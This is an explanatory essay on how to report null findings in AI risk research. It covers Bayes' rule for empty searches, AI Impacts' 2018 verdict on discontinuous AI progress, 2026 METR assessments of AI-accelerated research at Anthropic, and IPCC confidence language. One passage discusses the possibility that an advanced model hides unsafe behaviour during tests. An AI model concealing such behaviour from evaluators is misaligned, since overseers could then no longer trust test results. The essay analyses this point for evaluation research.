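# How to report finding no evidence: absence of evidence and evidence of absence in AI risk research

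## What finding nothing does and does not show

"We know of no compelling argument that X" is a common kind of conclusion in AI risk research, the study of how artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and how probable that harm is. Similar conclusions include "we found no evidence that X" and "the difference was not statistically significant". In each case, someone reports having looked for something and not found it. Readers usually want to know whether X is true, and they often take the sentence to mean that experts have checked and X is false. Sometimes they instead take it as a hint that something is wrong. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical researchers have struggled with sentences like these for decades.

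Suppose X is the claim that a certain AI model can copy itself to an outside computer without its developer's permission. A researcher could truthfully write "we know of no compelling argument that X" in four situations, and X could be quite probable in one and nearly ruled out in another. Nobody may have looked for evidence. Somebody may have run a weak search, such as an afternoon of trying prompts, and found nothing. A team may have run a strong search and found nothing after spending weeks on the model with a method that had caught the same ability in other models. Or there may be positive evidence against X, for example if engineers have shown that the model cannot access the file that stores its own trained parameters.

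*Absence of evidence* means that a search or study has not found support for a claim, whether or not it could have. *Evidence of absence* is an observation that makes the claim less probable, such as an empty result from a search that would probably have found the thing if it existed. A *confident negative* is a statement, presented or understood as well supported, that the claim is false or very improbable. Much of the confusion arises when a writer has only absence of evidence to report but a reader understands the report as a confident negative.

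### Bayes' rule for an empty search

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after a new observation, gives the amount by which an empty search should change someone's mind. The prior, p, is the probability of X before the search. Researchers often start from a base rate, meaning how often such things happen in a comparison class. Detection power, d, is the probability that the search would find the thing if it were there. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the search would seem to find it even if it were not there. After an empty search, the probability of X is

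p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that X is true and the search missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that X is false and the search found nothing.

Suppose a researcher gives X a 30% chance and uses a method that never raises false alarms. With a detection power of 20%, the chance that X is true and the search misses it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that X is false is 0.7, and 0.24 / 0.94 comes to about 26%. With a detection power of 90%, the same calculation gives 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. The weak search has barely moved the researcher. Other priors lead to other answers:

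| Detection power | Prior of 5% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody looked) | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| 20% (weak search) | 4% | 26% | 76% |
| 90% (strong search) | 0.5% | 4% | 29% |

The table has no row for positive evidence against X, because how much that evidence should lower the probability of X depends on what the evidence is. Someone who began with an 80% probability for X should still give it 29% after a strong search finds nothing, which is high if X is a dangerous ability.

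Several weak searches can together be roughly as informative as one strong search. Ten independent searches, each with a detection power of 20%, would all miss a true X only about 11% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve. If all ten teams try the same prompts, or share a mistaken idea of what the ability would look like, the tenth empty result adds almost nothing to the first.

Finding nothing also tends to be less informative than finding something. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, work out when this holds for a drug toxicity test. If a drug is equally likely to be toxic or harmless before the test, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one when the test beats guessing and is better at clearing harmless drugs than at catching toxic ones. For example, if a test catches 60% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of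 harmless ones, a positive result makes toxicity 92% probable, but a negative result makes harmlessness only 70% probable. Many clinical and psychological tests have this imbalance.

### The slogan

Finding nothing is evidence of absence if the search could have found something, so the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as stated. The probability that a researcher gives to X before a search must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable each outcome is. If finding something would raise the probability, finding nothing must therefore lower it. In the example above, the strong search has a 27% chance of success, which would raise the probability of X to 100%, and a 73% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to about 4%. The weighted average is the original 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality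 and AI risk, made this argument in a blog post quoted by the economics site Econlib. The slogan does hold where nobody searched or the search could not have succeeded, because detection power is then zero and the probability stays at 30%.

*Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, examines the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" by comparing how probable an observation would be under two rival hypotheses. The observation favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Sober's central example is a fossil midway in form between two living species. Finding one favours the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor over the hypothesis that they arose separately, so failing to find one must favour separate origins. Suppose palaeontologists had a one in a thousand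 chance of finding such a fossil if the species share an ancestor, and no chance otherwise. Then failing to find one was 99.9% probable if they share an ancestor and certain if they don't, a ratio of 1.001, which is too close to 1 to justify changing one's mind. People who repeat the slogan are often right that an empty search proves very little, but they are wrong to make it a rule that an empty search never counts.

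Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, collect cases where finding nothing is good evidence of absence. Someone who looks for her keys on a bookshelf and sees only books concludes that the keys are not there. Astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, and after enough failures concluded that it did not exist. Brown and Key hold that the inference is sound when the method of looking is sound and one could reasonably expect evidence if the hypothesis were true. They also collect abuses of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, used it with reporters in 2002 when he had no evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The slogan is true of a poor search, but it could not show whether the search for Iraqi weapons had been poor.

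Brown and Key's most disputed example shows why arguments of this type are hard to settle. They argue that fish do not feel pain because animals that feel pain have certain neural circuits, and nobody has found such circuits in fish. Critics answer that some other, unidentified region of the fish brain might produce pain. The dispute is about detection power, or whether a fish that felt pain would have had the particular circuits that researchers looked for. Brown and Key respond by placing the burden of proof on those who think that fish feel pain. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it doesn't make the search any more likely to detect pain in fish that feel it.

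### When the event has not happened yet

Some searches consist of watching for an event over many trials. If the event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. After 300 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because an event with a 1% rate would fail to occur in 300 trials about 5% of the time, which is the conventional cut-off.

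The rule assumes that the trials resemble later use and that somebody would notice the event. If observers catch only half of all complications, the bound doubles.

Both assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls AI alignment (keeping the behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values) "an evidence-of-absence problem", because researchers must justify the belief that no unacceptable failure will occur. The range of possible inputs to such a system is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover it. Even under fixed conditions, showing that failures are very rare can take an impractical amount of testing. Navaie mentions, as an analogy and not as a target for AI, that commercial aviation aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule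 of three, testing alone could support that figure only after 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight.

Navaie adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during tests, so an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. By Bayes' rule, this is true only if deceptive models pass more often than safe ones. That could happen, for instance, if safe models sometimes fail a test that a deceptive model would recognise and take care to pass. If deceptive models pass often, but no more often than safe ones, a pass is at best weak evidence of safety, and it is not evidence of danger.

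### Looking for arguments

"We know of no compelling argument" reports a search for arguments, which are harder to search for than keys or complications. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove that finding no good argument for a hypothesis lowers its probability under three conditions. First, the searcher does not know how many good arguments exist. Second, the more good arguments there are, the more probable the hypothesis is and the less likely she is to find none. Third, the search result bears on the hypothesis only as evidence of how many good arguments exist, so if she already knew there were ten, failing to find them would not change the probability of the hypothesis.

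Suppose there is an even chance that a good argument for X exists, and that X is 60% likely if one does and 20% likely if none does. The probability of X is then 40%. If a search with a 50% chance of finding an existing argument finds nothing, the chance that a good argument exists drops from one half to one third, and the probability of X drops to 33%. Even a perfect search that found nothing would only lower it to 20%, because a claim can be true even if nobody has a good argument for it. Searching for an object is different, since a complete search of the shelf proves that the keys are not on it.

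Detection power is also harder to estimate when the search is for an argument. It depends on whom the searcher asked, since the people who take X seriously may all work in a few companies or write for one small circle. It also depends on whether they wrote their case down or only made it in conversation with colleagues, and on whether the searcher can recognise a good argument. If the search has an even chance of getting past each of these three obstacles, its detection power is one in eight.

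Whether an argument is "compelling" depends partly on the searcher's standards, so a report of finding none is stronger evidence when the searcher is easy to persuade. Suppose the claim that a good argument for X exists has a prior of 30%. A demanding searcher would report finding one 20% of the time if it existed and 1% of the time if it did not. If this searcher reports finding none, the probability falls only to 26%. A generous searcher would report finding one 90% of the time if it existed and 40% of the time if it did not, so the same report from them lowers the probability to 7%. Readers may well be more impressed, though, when the report comes from a famous sceptic.

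Eva and Hartmann raise the main objection to their own result, which is that it also applies to the opposite claim. If nobody has found a good argument against X either, the same theorem lowers the probability that X is false, so anyone who counts only one of the two failures ignores part of the evidence. Eva and Hartmann allow for exceptions. The philosopher N. R. Hanson, for example, thought that "green goblins do not exist" needs no support beyond the lack of any reason to believe in goblins. Few claims about AI risk are like this. "This model will stay under human control" is as much a prediction as its opposite, so a researcher who has looked for arguments on only one side has not finished the search.

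### Likelihood and confidence

The table of priors shows two ways to arrive at a 4% probability of X. One researcher starts from a base rate of 5%, searches badly and finds nothing. Another starts from 30%, searches well and finds nothing. They agree on the *likelihood* of X (how probable it is) but should differ in their *confidence* (how good they think the evidence behind that figure is). Climate and intelligence bodies have official scales for both.

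Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence with a doctor who tells a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease. The doctor may be relying only on the disease's rarity, or may have run many tests on this patient. Confidence can vary like this at any level of probability. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it.

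Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence (how little the judgement depends on prior assumptions), the range of opinion that reasonable people could hold, and how far the judgement would shift with new information. In a separate article on intelligence estimates, they argue that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates the possible shift. This applies well to searches that find nothing. Suppose a reader with a prior of 30% for X hears that a search found nothing, but not how good it was, and thinks detection powers of 20% and 90% equally probable. She should put X at about 16%. Learning the search's detection power would move her to 26% if it was 20%, or to 4% if it was 90%. On the standard theory of rational choice, she can use the 16% and ignore how shaky it is if she must act at once. But if she can wait, she has good reason to ask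 about the search first.

"No compelling evidence that X" is, taken literally, a remark about the evidence. It belongs with confidence. Readers tend to file it under likelihood.

### What the listener adds

Part of the explanation is that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by giving as much information as the occasion requires and saying nothing for which they lack adequate evidence (Grice, 1975, *Logic and Conversation*). Listeners use these expectations to infer things the speaker never said. When a research institute announces that it found no compelling argument for X, listeners presume that it searched properly, because they expect someone who had only glanced at the literature to say so or keep quiet.

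The same habit can produce the opposite reading. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener is left wondering why prison came up. Similarly, a company that announces, unprompted, that it has no evidence that its product is dangerous may make customers wonder why it raised the subject. *'Damned by faint praise'* gives a Bayesian account of a related effect, in which mildly good news lowers a listener's opinion. The account depends on epistemic closure, the degree to which a source can be presumed to have mentioned everything relevant.

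Hahn and colleagues explain closure with a railway timetable. If it lists no stop at Hatfield, passengers conclude that the train does not stop there, since a timetable is supposed to be complete. Closure is less certain with replies to a picnic invitation. The organiser learns nothing from "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming" if no one has answered yet, but a good deal if everybody else has. In one of their experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should now be. Arguments for a positive conclusion scored 4.53 on average and arguments for a negative one 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, averaged 3.21. A respected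 institute's report of finding nothing may therefore persuade people regardless of how well the institute searched.

People do adjust what they infer from an absence when they can see how much it should surprise them, which two experiments in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) examined. They also adjust when a speaker tells them how much she has checked. In *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013), 50 participants read about people such as Laura, whose company has received three letters of a kind that almost always contain checks. Laura says on the phone that some of the letters have checks inside. When she said she had looked at all three, participants inferred that not all of them did, although "some" does not strictly rule out "all". When she said she had looked at only one or two, participants did not draw that inference.

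That comparison includes only the participants who were fairly sure that Laura's knowledge was incomplete. Across the whole group, people with $100 to divide still bet an average of $27 that she knew the exact number of checks when she had opened one letter, and $35 when she had opened two. Laura was reporting something she had found, so the figures may not apply to reports of finding nothing. But some listeners assumed her search was complete even though she had plainly stated its limits immediately before making the claim.

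## AI Impacts on sudden progress: "we do not know of seemingly compelling arguments"

In February 2018 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, published a web page titled *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The page lists eleven arguments for expecting AI progress to jump suddenly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and gives a reply to each. Whether to expect a jump matters for planning, because a large one could give one company or one AI system a decisive advantage over everyone else.

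AI Impacts calls a jump of this kind a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020), a collection of historical cases, gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A technology that speeds up over many small steps may never have a discontinuity in this sense, however fast it ends up progressing.

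### Two versions of one sentence

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* opens with its conclusion, which has two versions. On the AI Impacts wiki, it begins "We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments", meaning arguments for thinking a large discontinuity is more likely than the base rate implies. In an undated copy on the group's main website, it begins "We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical.

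It is unclear which version is older. The wiki copy has a publication date of 23 February 2018 and a last update of 26 May 2020, but its footer records an edit in September 2023 by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. These dates do not show when either sentence was written. The "aren't convinced" version also appears in a list of featured articles on the AI Impacts website, but that list is undated too. Grace's announcement from the day after publication, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), would fit both versions, since she wrote that she did not find any of the arguments she had collected "that compelling yet".

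"We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments" sounds like the conclusion of people who have surveyed a whole field. "We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen" is plainly a judgement by particular people about particular arguments, so a reader may ask who they are and where they looked. It also allows that there may be arguments they haven't seen.

The two versions also set different bars. An argument can seem compelling and still fail to convince, so knowing of no *seemingly* compelling argument is a stronger claim than knowing of no convincing one. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the bar is lower, so the wiki version, taken literally, should change a reader's view more. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the page, because the arguments evidently seemed compelling to some people. AI Impacts wrote that many thinkers on the topic disagreed with it, and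 suspected that it had misunderstood a stronger form of one argument that others find compelling.

### The base rate inside the sentence

Both versions end by saying that AI Impacts has no convincing reason to put the probability of a large discontinuity above "the extremely low base rate for all technologies". Including the base rate turns a remark about missing arguments into a forecast. Similarly, a meteorologist who sees no reason to put the chance of rain above the base rate is predicting a dry day in the Sahara but a wet one in Bergen. Anyone who accepts AI Impacts' whole sentence will think a jump very unlikely, almost entirely because of the base rate, since the failed search for arguments only leaves that estimate unchanged.

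So the sentence depends on the base rate, for which the evidence in 2018 was thin. AI Impacts wrote that jumps of more than about ten years of progress seemed rare. It had verified around five, knew of several other likely cases, and had not finished looking. The body of the page called the chance of a particular discontinuity "quite low", and the phrase "extremely low" appears only in the summary.

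In April 2020 the group completed a much larger count, which covered 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the temperature at which materials superconduct. Ten events clearly broke with the earlier trend, each by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the Paris Gun, a German First World War cannon that could shoot 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile. Another five events produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 more produced jumps from trends too irregular for the group to be sure. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, clear discontinuity.

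*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that discontinuities were more common than Grace had thought, "though still not that common". Many of the early suggestions had turned out not to be discontinuous, and she had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed. Then the team received better suggestions and also found jumps where it was not especially looking for them. She concluded that there had been a fair number all along and that the efforts to find them "just weren't very effective".

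The 32% figure is not the base rate for AI either, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps and so treats the figure as a loose upper bound. It also covers jumps at any point in histories that can run for centuries, while a forecaster wants the chance of a jump in a particular stretch of years. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, clear discontinuities a year, or about 2% over two decades. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02% a year, or 0.4% over two decades, largely because some trends begin with thousands of years of poor data. But someone who watches ten independent measures of AI progress, each with a 2% chance of a jump, has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. "Extremely low" is therefore a fair description of the chance that one measure will jump, but a poor one of the chance that something important about AI will.

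AI Impacts last updated the wiki page in May 2020, a month after this count. The page still contains the phrase "around five examples", the reference to an unfinished investigation, and the word "extremely".

### The hedges

The next sentence of the summary is much more cautious. AI Impacts wrote that the topic is controversial and many thinkers disagree, "so we consider this an open question". It later called the arguments uncompelling, "but not decisively so". On the argument that AI will speed up its own development, it knew of no strong reason to expect an exceptional effect, but noted that the topic was widely discussed, "so contenders probably exist". In her announcement, Grace wrote that many people who had thought about the question gave substantial probability to a "local takeoff", in which a single AI project pulls far ahead of the rest, "so I am probably missing things". She asked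 readers to send in what she had missed, and noted that the evidence often seemed to exist only in personal conversations.

We can give an event an extremely low probability and still consider the question open only if we have little confidence in that probability. Suppose a reader accepts 2% as the base rate, but thinks there is a 20% chance that AI Impacts missed a sound argument, and that such an argument would make a jump 50% likely. Her overall probability is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 12%, so the hedge raises her estimate about sixfold. AI Impacts didn't estimate the chance that it had missed an argument, so each reader has to guess, and a reader who stops at the first sentence won't know to do so.

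One of the eleven entries reports no search. AI Impacts had heard that AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games with one method, was a discontinuity in game-playing, but it had not investigated the claim or looked closely for jumps elsewhere in AI. "We aren't convinced" is true of this entry only because AI Impacts had not checked. The 2020 count partly addressed this by including two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition, neither of which had a jump of more than ten years.

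### What would have changed AI Impacts' mind

Most entries on the page contain the argument, the counterarguments, a "status" paragraph with the group's current verdict, and a list of findings that would make the argument compelling.

The entry on the intelligence explosion is an example. The argument is that human intelligence improves many things, but people have not been able to improve their own brains much. AI systems could contribute directly to making better AI systems, so each step would make the next one faster, and progress could run away. AI Impacts noted that this is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though it might look much like one from the outside. Its counterargument is another base rate. Positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who expects this one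 to do so needs a reason beyond the existence of the loop. The status paragraph says that the counterargument currently seems stronger. The original argument would be strong if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models of the variables in the loop suggested very fast growth in intelligence.

The brain-scaling argument is that if humans differ from their closest relatives mainly in brain size, then a modest increase in size brought an enormous gain in ability, and larger computers might do the same for AI. AI Impacts gave two replies. First, evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids on that measure. Chimpanzees may be bad at physics because they were never selected for it, in which case a chimp-sized brain built for physics might do reasonably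 well. Second, if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they approached AGI, and no cheap improvement would be left to cause a jump.

AI Impacts called this argument weak, but listed three questions whose answers could strengthen it. Are individual humans radically better than apes on particular cognitive measures, and might evolution have been optimising for those measures? How much of human success comes from individual ability rather than the ability to share inventions? How does brain size relate quantitatively to intelligence or to particular skills?

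These lists are the best part of the page, and other research bodies should copy them. Because the conditions that would change the verdict are written down, critics know which evidence to bring, and anyone can check years later whether the verdict still holds. The lists would be more useful with thresholds. "Very fast intelligence growth" could mean a doubling in a year or in an afternoon, and the brain-scaling questions are listed without the answers that would support the argument. Still, writing down even a vague condition in advance makes it harder to explain away later evidence that meets it.

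### When silence is evidence

Fourteen months after the page appeared, a user of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked where the rebuttals were to it and to "Takeoff Speeds", an essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had published at about the same time. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and Christiano argued that it would be more gradual than many in the field expected. The user described both pieces as forceful takedowns of the arguments for a sudden takeoff, although AI Impacts had said only that it wasn't convinced and that the question was open. The user had seen no convincing reply from an established researcher, and wrote that the longer this lasted, the less weight believers in a sudden takeoff deserved. Another participant still gave some weight to the people who disagreed, but now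 assumed a continuous takeoff in most of their work.

Rob Bensinger replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers were the best-known proponents of a fast takeoff. He said the lack of a substantive response did not mean they agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement unimportant. MIRI was trying to minimise the time its researchers spent outside their main research, and their views had many parts that would take a while to explain.

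Like any other empty search, silence from opponents is informative to the extent that they would have published a good answer if they had one. Suppose there was a 50% chance that MIRI had a good rebuttal, and a 10% chance that it would publish something persuasive within fourteen months even without one. If MIRI would have published a good rebuttal 90% of the time, its silence lowers the chance that one existed from 50% to 10%. If it was busy and would have published only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. Bensinger's explanation brings the case closer to the second calculation. It isn't conclusive, since people with no good answer can also say that they are busy. But MIRI had reasons not to write other than lacking a good rebuttal, and the forum user could have asked about them before drawing a conclusion.

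The user's idea that longer silence is stronger evidence is also only sometimes right. It holds if each month brings a new chance of a reply. But if MIRI had decided in the first month to spend its time elsewhere, the next thirteen months of silence added almost no evidence.

Yudkowsky (2021), MIRI's most prominent researcher, commented on "Takeoff Speeds" at another researcher's request, more than three years after the essay appeared. He disagreed from the start and called one of Christiano's ways of framing the dispute "disingenuous". Whether or not his objections are good, they show that the earlier silence was not agreement.

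Lukas Gloor, who also answered on the forum, had a different worry. He said he was not a proponent of a sudden takeoff and had not thought about the subject at great length, then sketched why the two pieces had not wholly convinced him. He suggested, among other things, that an AI might cross a threshold in knowing how to learn and then teach itself from the internet far more efficiently. He asked readers not to move much further against a sudden takeoff if they found the sketch weak. This was sensible, because a poor argument can do more damage than none if readers take it for the best one available. A weak sketch by someone who is not a proponent is very little evidence of what the strongest proponent could produce.

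The exchange also showed that a search for arguments that progress will be *discontinuous* can miss arguments that it will be *very fast*. Bensinger quoted Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, who said that people who used the label "discontinuity" were usually misinterpreting his position. Soares thought that some systems, especially ones that rewrite themselves, probably would leap as they learned, but he did not see this as the central disagreement. He thought it mattered more that somebody might build a new kind of system that improved along a much steeper curve than existing ones. Grace answered that she had usually meant one system doing much better than the last, which makes the difference between their positions smaller. Gloor pointed out that a curve with no jump in it could still be steep enough to put a developer with a two-month lead far ahead of its rivals. AI Impacts' sentence was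 only about discontinuity, so readers should not have taken it as reassurance about speed, and AI Impacts' own remark about the intelligence explosion should have warned them against doing so.

### The feedback loop in 2026

AI Impacts' conditions for the intelligence explosion were hard to test in 2018, because AI systems were not doing much AI research, but by late 2026 they were doing a substantial amount. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and staffing, and about fifteen interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic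 was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment to help from AI, and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's figure for the main benchmark index as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out much of this uncertainty, along with the restriction to well-defined tasks, when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing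 its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

This speedup is far from a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings 1.9 years of progress, so Anthropic gained about eleven months, spread over several models. A jump of ten years would be a different kind of event, and METR did not report one. The 2018 sentence was about large discontinuities, so this result does not contradict it.

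The counterargument on feedback loops has held up less well. AI Impacts wanted a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. If METR is right, the loop exists and has already accounted for most of a doubling in pace at one leading company. That is a much better reason to expect a fast loop than anybody had in 2018. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because it covers only a year or so at a single company. The second condition, a quantitative model that implies very fast growth, is further from being met. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts that extend Anthropic's internal trends to AI leading its research by the middle of 2027, but extending a trend assumes that the loop will continue without explaining why. On AI Impacts' own terms, the intelligence explosion should no longer have the status it had in 2018, and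 the page should say that the first condition is partly met.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Before the investigation, they could have truthfully written that they knew of no compelling evidence for it, and a reader who took that as a confident negative would have been wrong within months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version of the same document, METR found that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July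 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's assessment also contains a negative finding, but one that supports the possibility of faster progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz lists this as "no observed bottlenecks", which describes what METR saw, but he earlier wrote that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", which is a claim about future progress. How worrying the finding is depends on whether METR would have noticed a bottleneck if there were one. Outsiders cannot judge that because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible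 interpretations.

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If that continues, a benchmark that shows no jump will be weaker evidence that none has happened.

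## Climate assessment: what "low confidence" and "unlikely" mean to readers

Climate scientists often have to report on changes that their records may be too poor to show. Hurricanes, for example, are rare and older records of them are incomplete, so decades of data can show no trend even if there is one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors two fixed sets of terms for such cases, one for how probable something is and one for how good the evidence is. Even so, some readers who learn that scientists cannot yet see a change conclude that there is none.

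### The two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains the vocabulary. A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The team uses both ratings to choose a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". No formula determines the level, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same ratings, but confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement. These levels are not probabilities, so "high confidence" that rainfall will increase does not mean an 80% or 90% chance of more rain.

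Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC kept this scale for its 2021 report. The ranges overlap, so "unlikely" can describe a 30% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) tested the 2001 version of the scale on students, in which "unlikely" meant 10–33%. Readers who expect authors to be as informative as possible may still infer a probability above 10%, because the authors could otherwise have written "very unlikely". But the official definition no longer supports that inference, which is a real loss if the event is a catastrophe.

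Authors should normally state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and they can then omit the confidence level. With weaker evidence, they usually state only their confidence level. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report that without a confidence level. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, a rule that addresses the ambiguous 50% Friedman and Zeckhauser described. Under these rules, a group that had spent one afternoon trying to get an AI model to copy itself would have to report "limited evidence" rather than call the ability "unlikely".

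Mastrandrea and colleagues also told authors to report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they were presenting them. Low confidence in an IPCC report should therefore mark an important question that is still open. They warned that authors can frame findings to avoid either false positives or false negatives, and that this choice affects which information they emphasise. Authors who write "no increase detected" are usually trying to avoid false positives.

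*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the vocabulary inconsistently in the assessment for which Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote it. Critics also still found the differences between its scales unclear. Newspaper readers will have more trouble with these words than specialists who have written instructions.

### "Neither implies nor excludes"

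The everyday meaning of "low confidence" can mislead readers. Someone who has low confidence in a builder expects him to do a bad job. But an IPCC author with low confidence in an increase in hurricanes does not necessarily think there was no increase, and may have just as little confidence in a decrease.

In the *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's special report on extreme events, Allen, Barros and colleagues (2012) wrote that low confidence in observed changes in an extreme "neither implies nor excludes" a change in that extreme. They explained that extreme events are rare, so scientists have few data on them, and that the rarer the event, the harder it is to identify a long-term change.

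Tropical cyclones and floods show how the rule applies. Allen and colleagues had low confidence in any increase in cyclone activity over 40 years or more, after allowing for changes in how well storms could be observed. Satellites can record storms that ships and coastal stations would have missed, so a raw count can rise even if the weather stays the same. For floods, river gauges covered too few places and years, changes in land use and engineering had altered rivers independently of climate, and the evidence conflicted. Allen and colleagues therefore had low confidence at the global scale "regarding even the sign of these changes".

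The flood sentence is harder to misread than the cyclone sentence because it mentions both increases and decreases. Readers can't easily mistake "we don't know whether floods have increased or decreased" for "floods have not increased". The cyclone sentence mentions only increases, so a reader who takes "low confidence" in its everyday sense will conclude that cyclones have not become worse.

Allen and colleagues used another safeguard when they reported the cost of disasters. Losses had risen mainly because more people and property were exposed. After adjusting for wealth and population, researchers had not attributed the long-term trend to climate change, but "a role for climate change has not been excluded". Quoting only half of that sentence will mislead people. Allen and colleagues also listed weaknesses in the studies, such as short records and a focus on cyclones, for which the evidence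 of any trend was poor.

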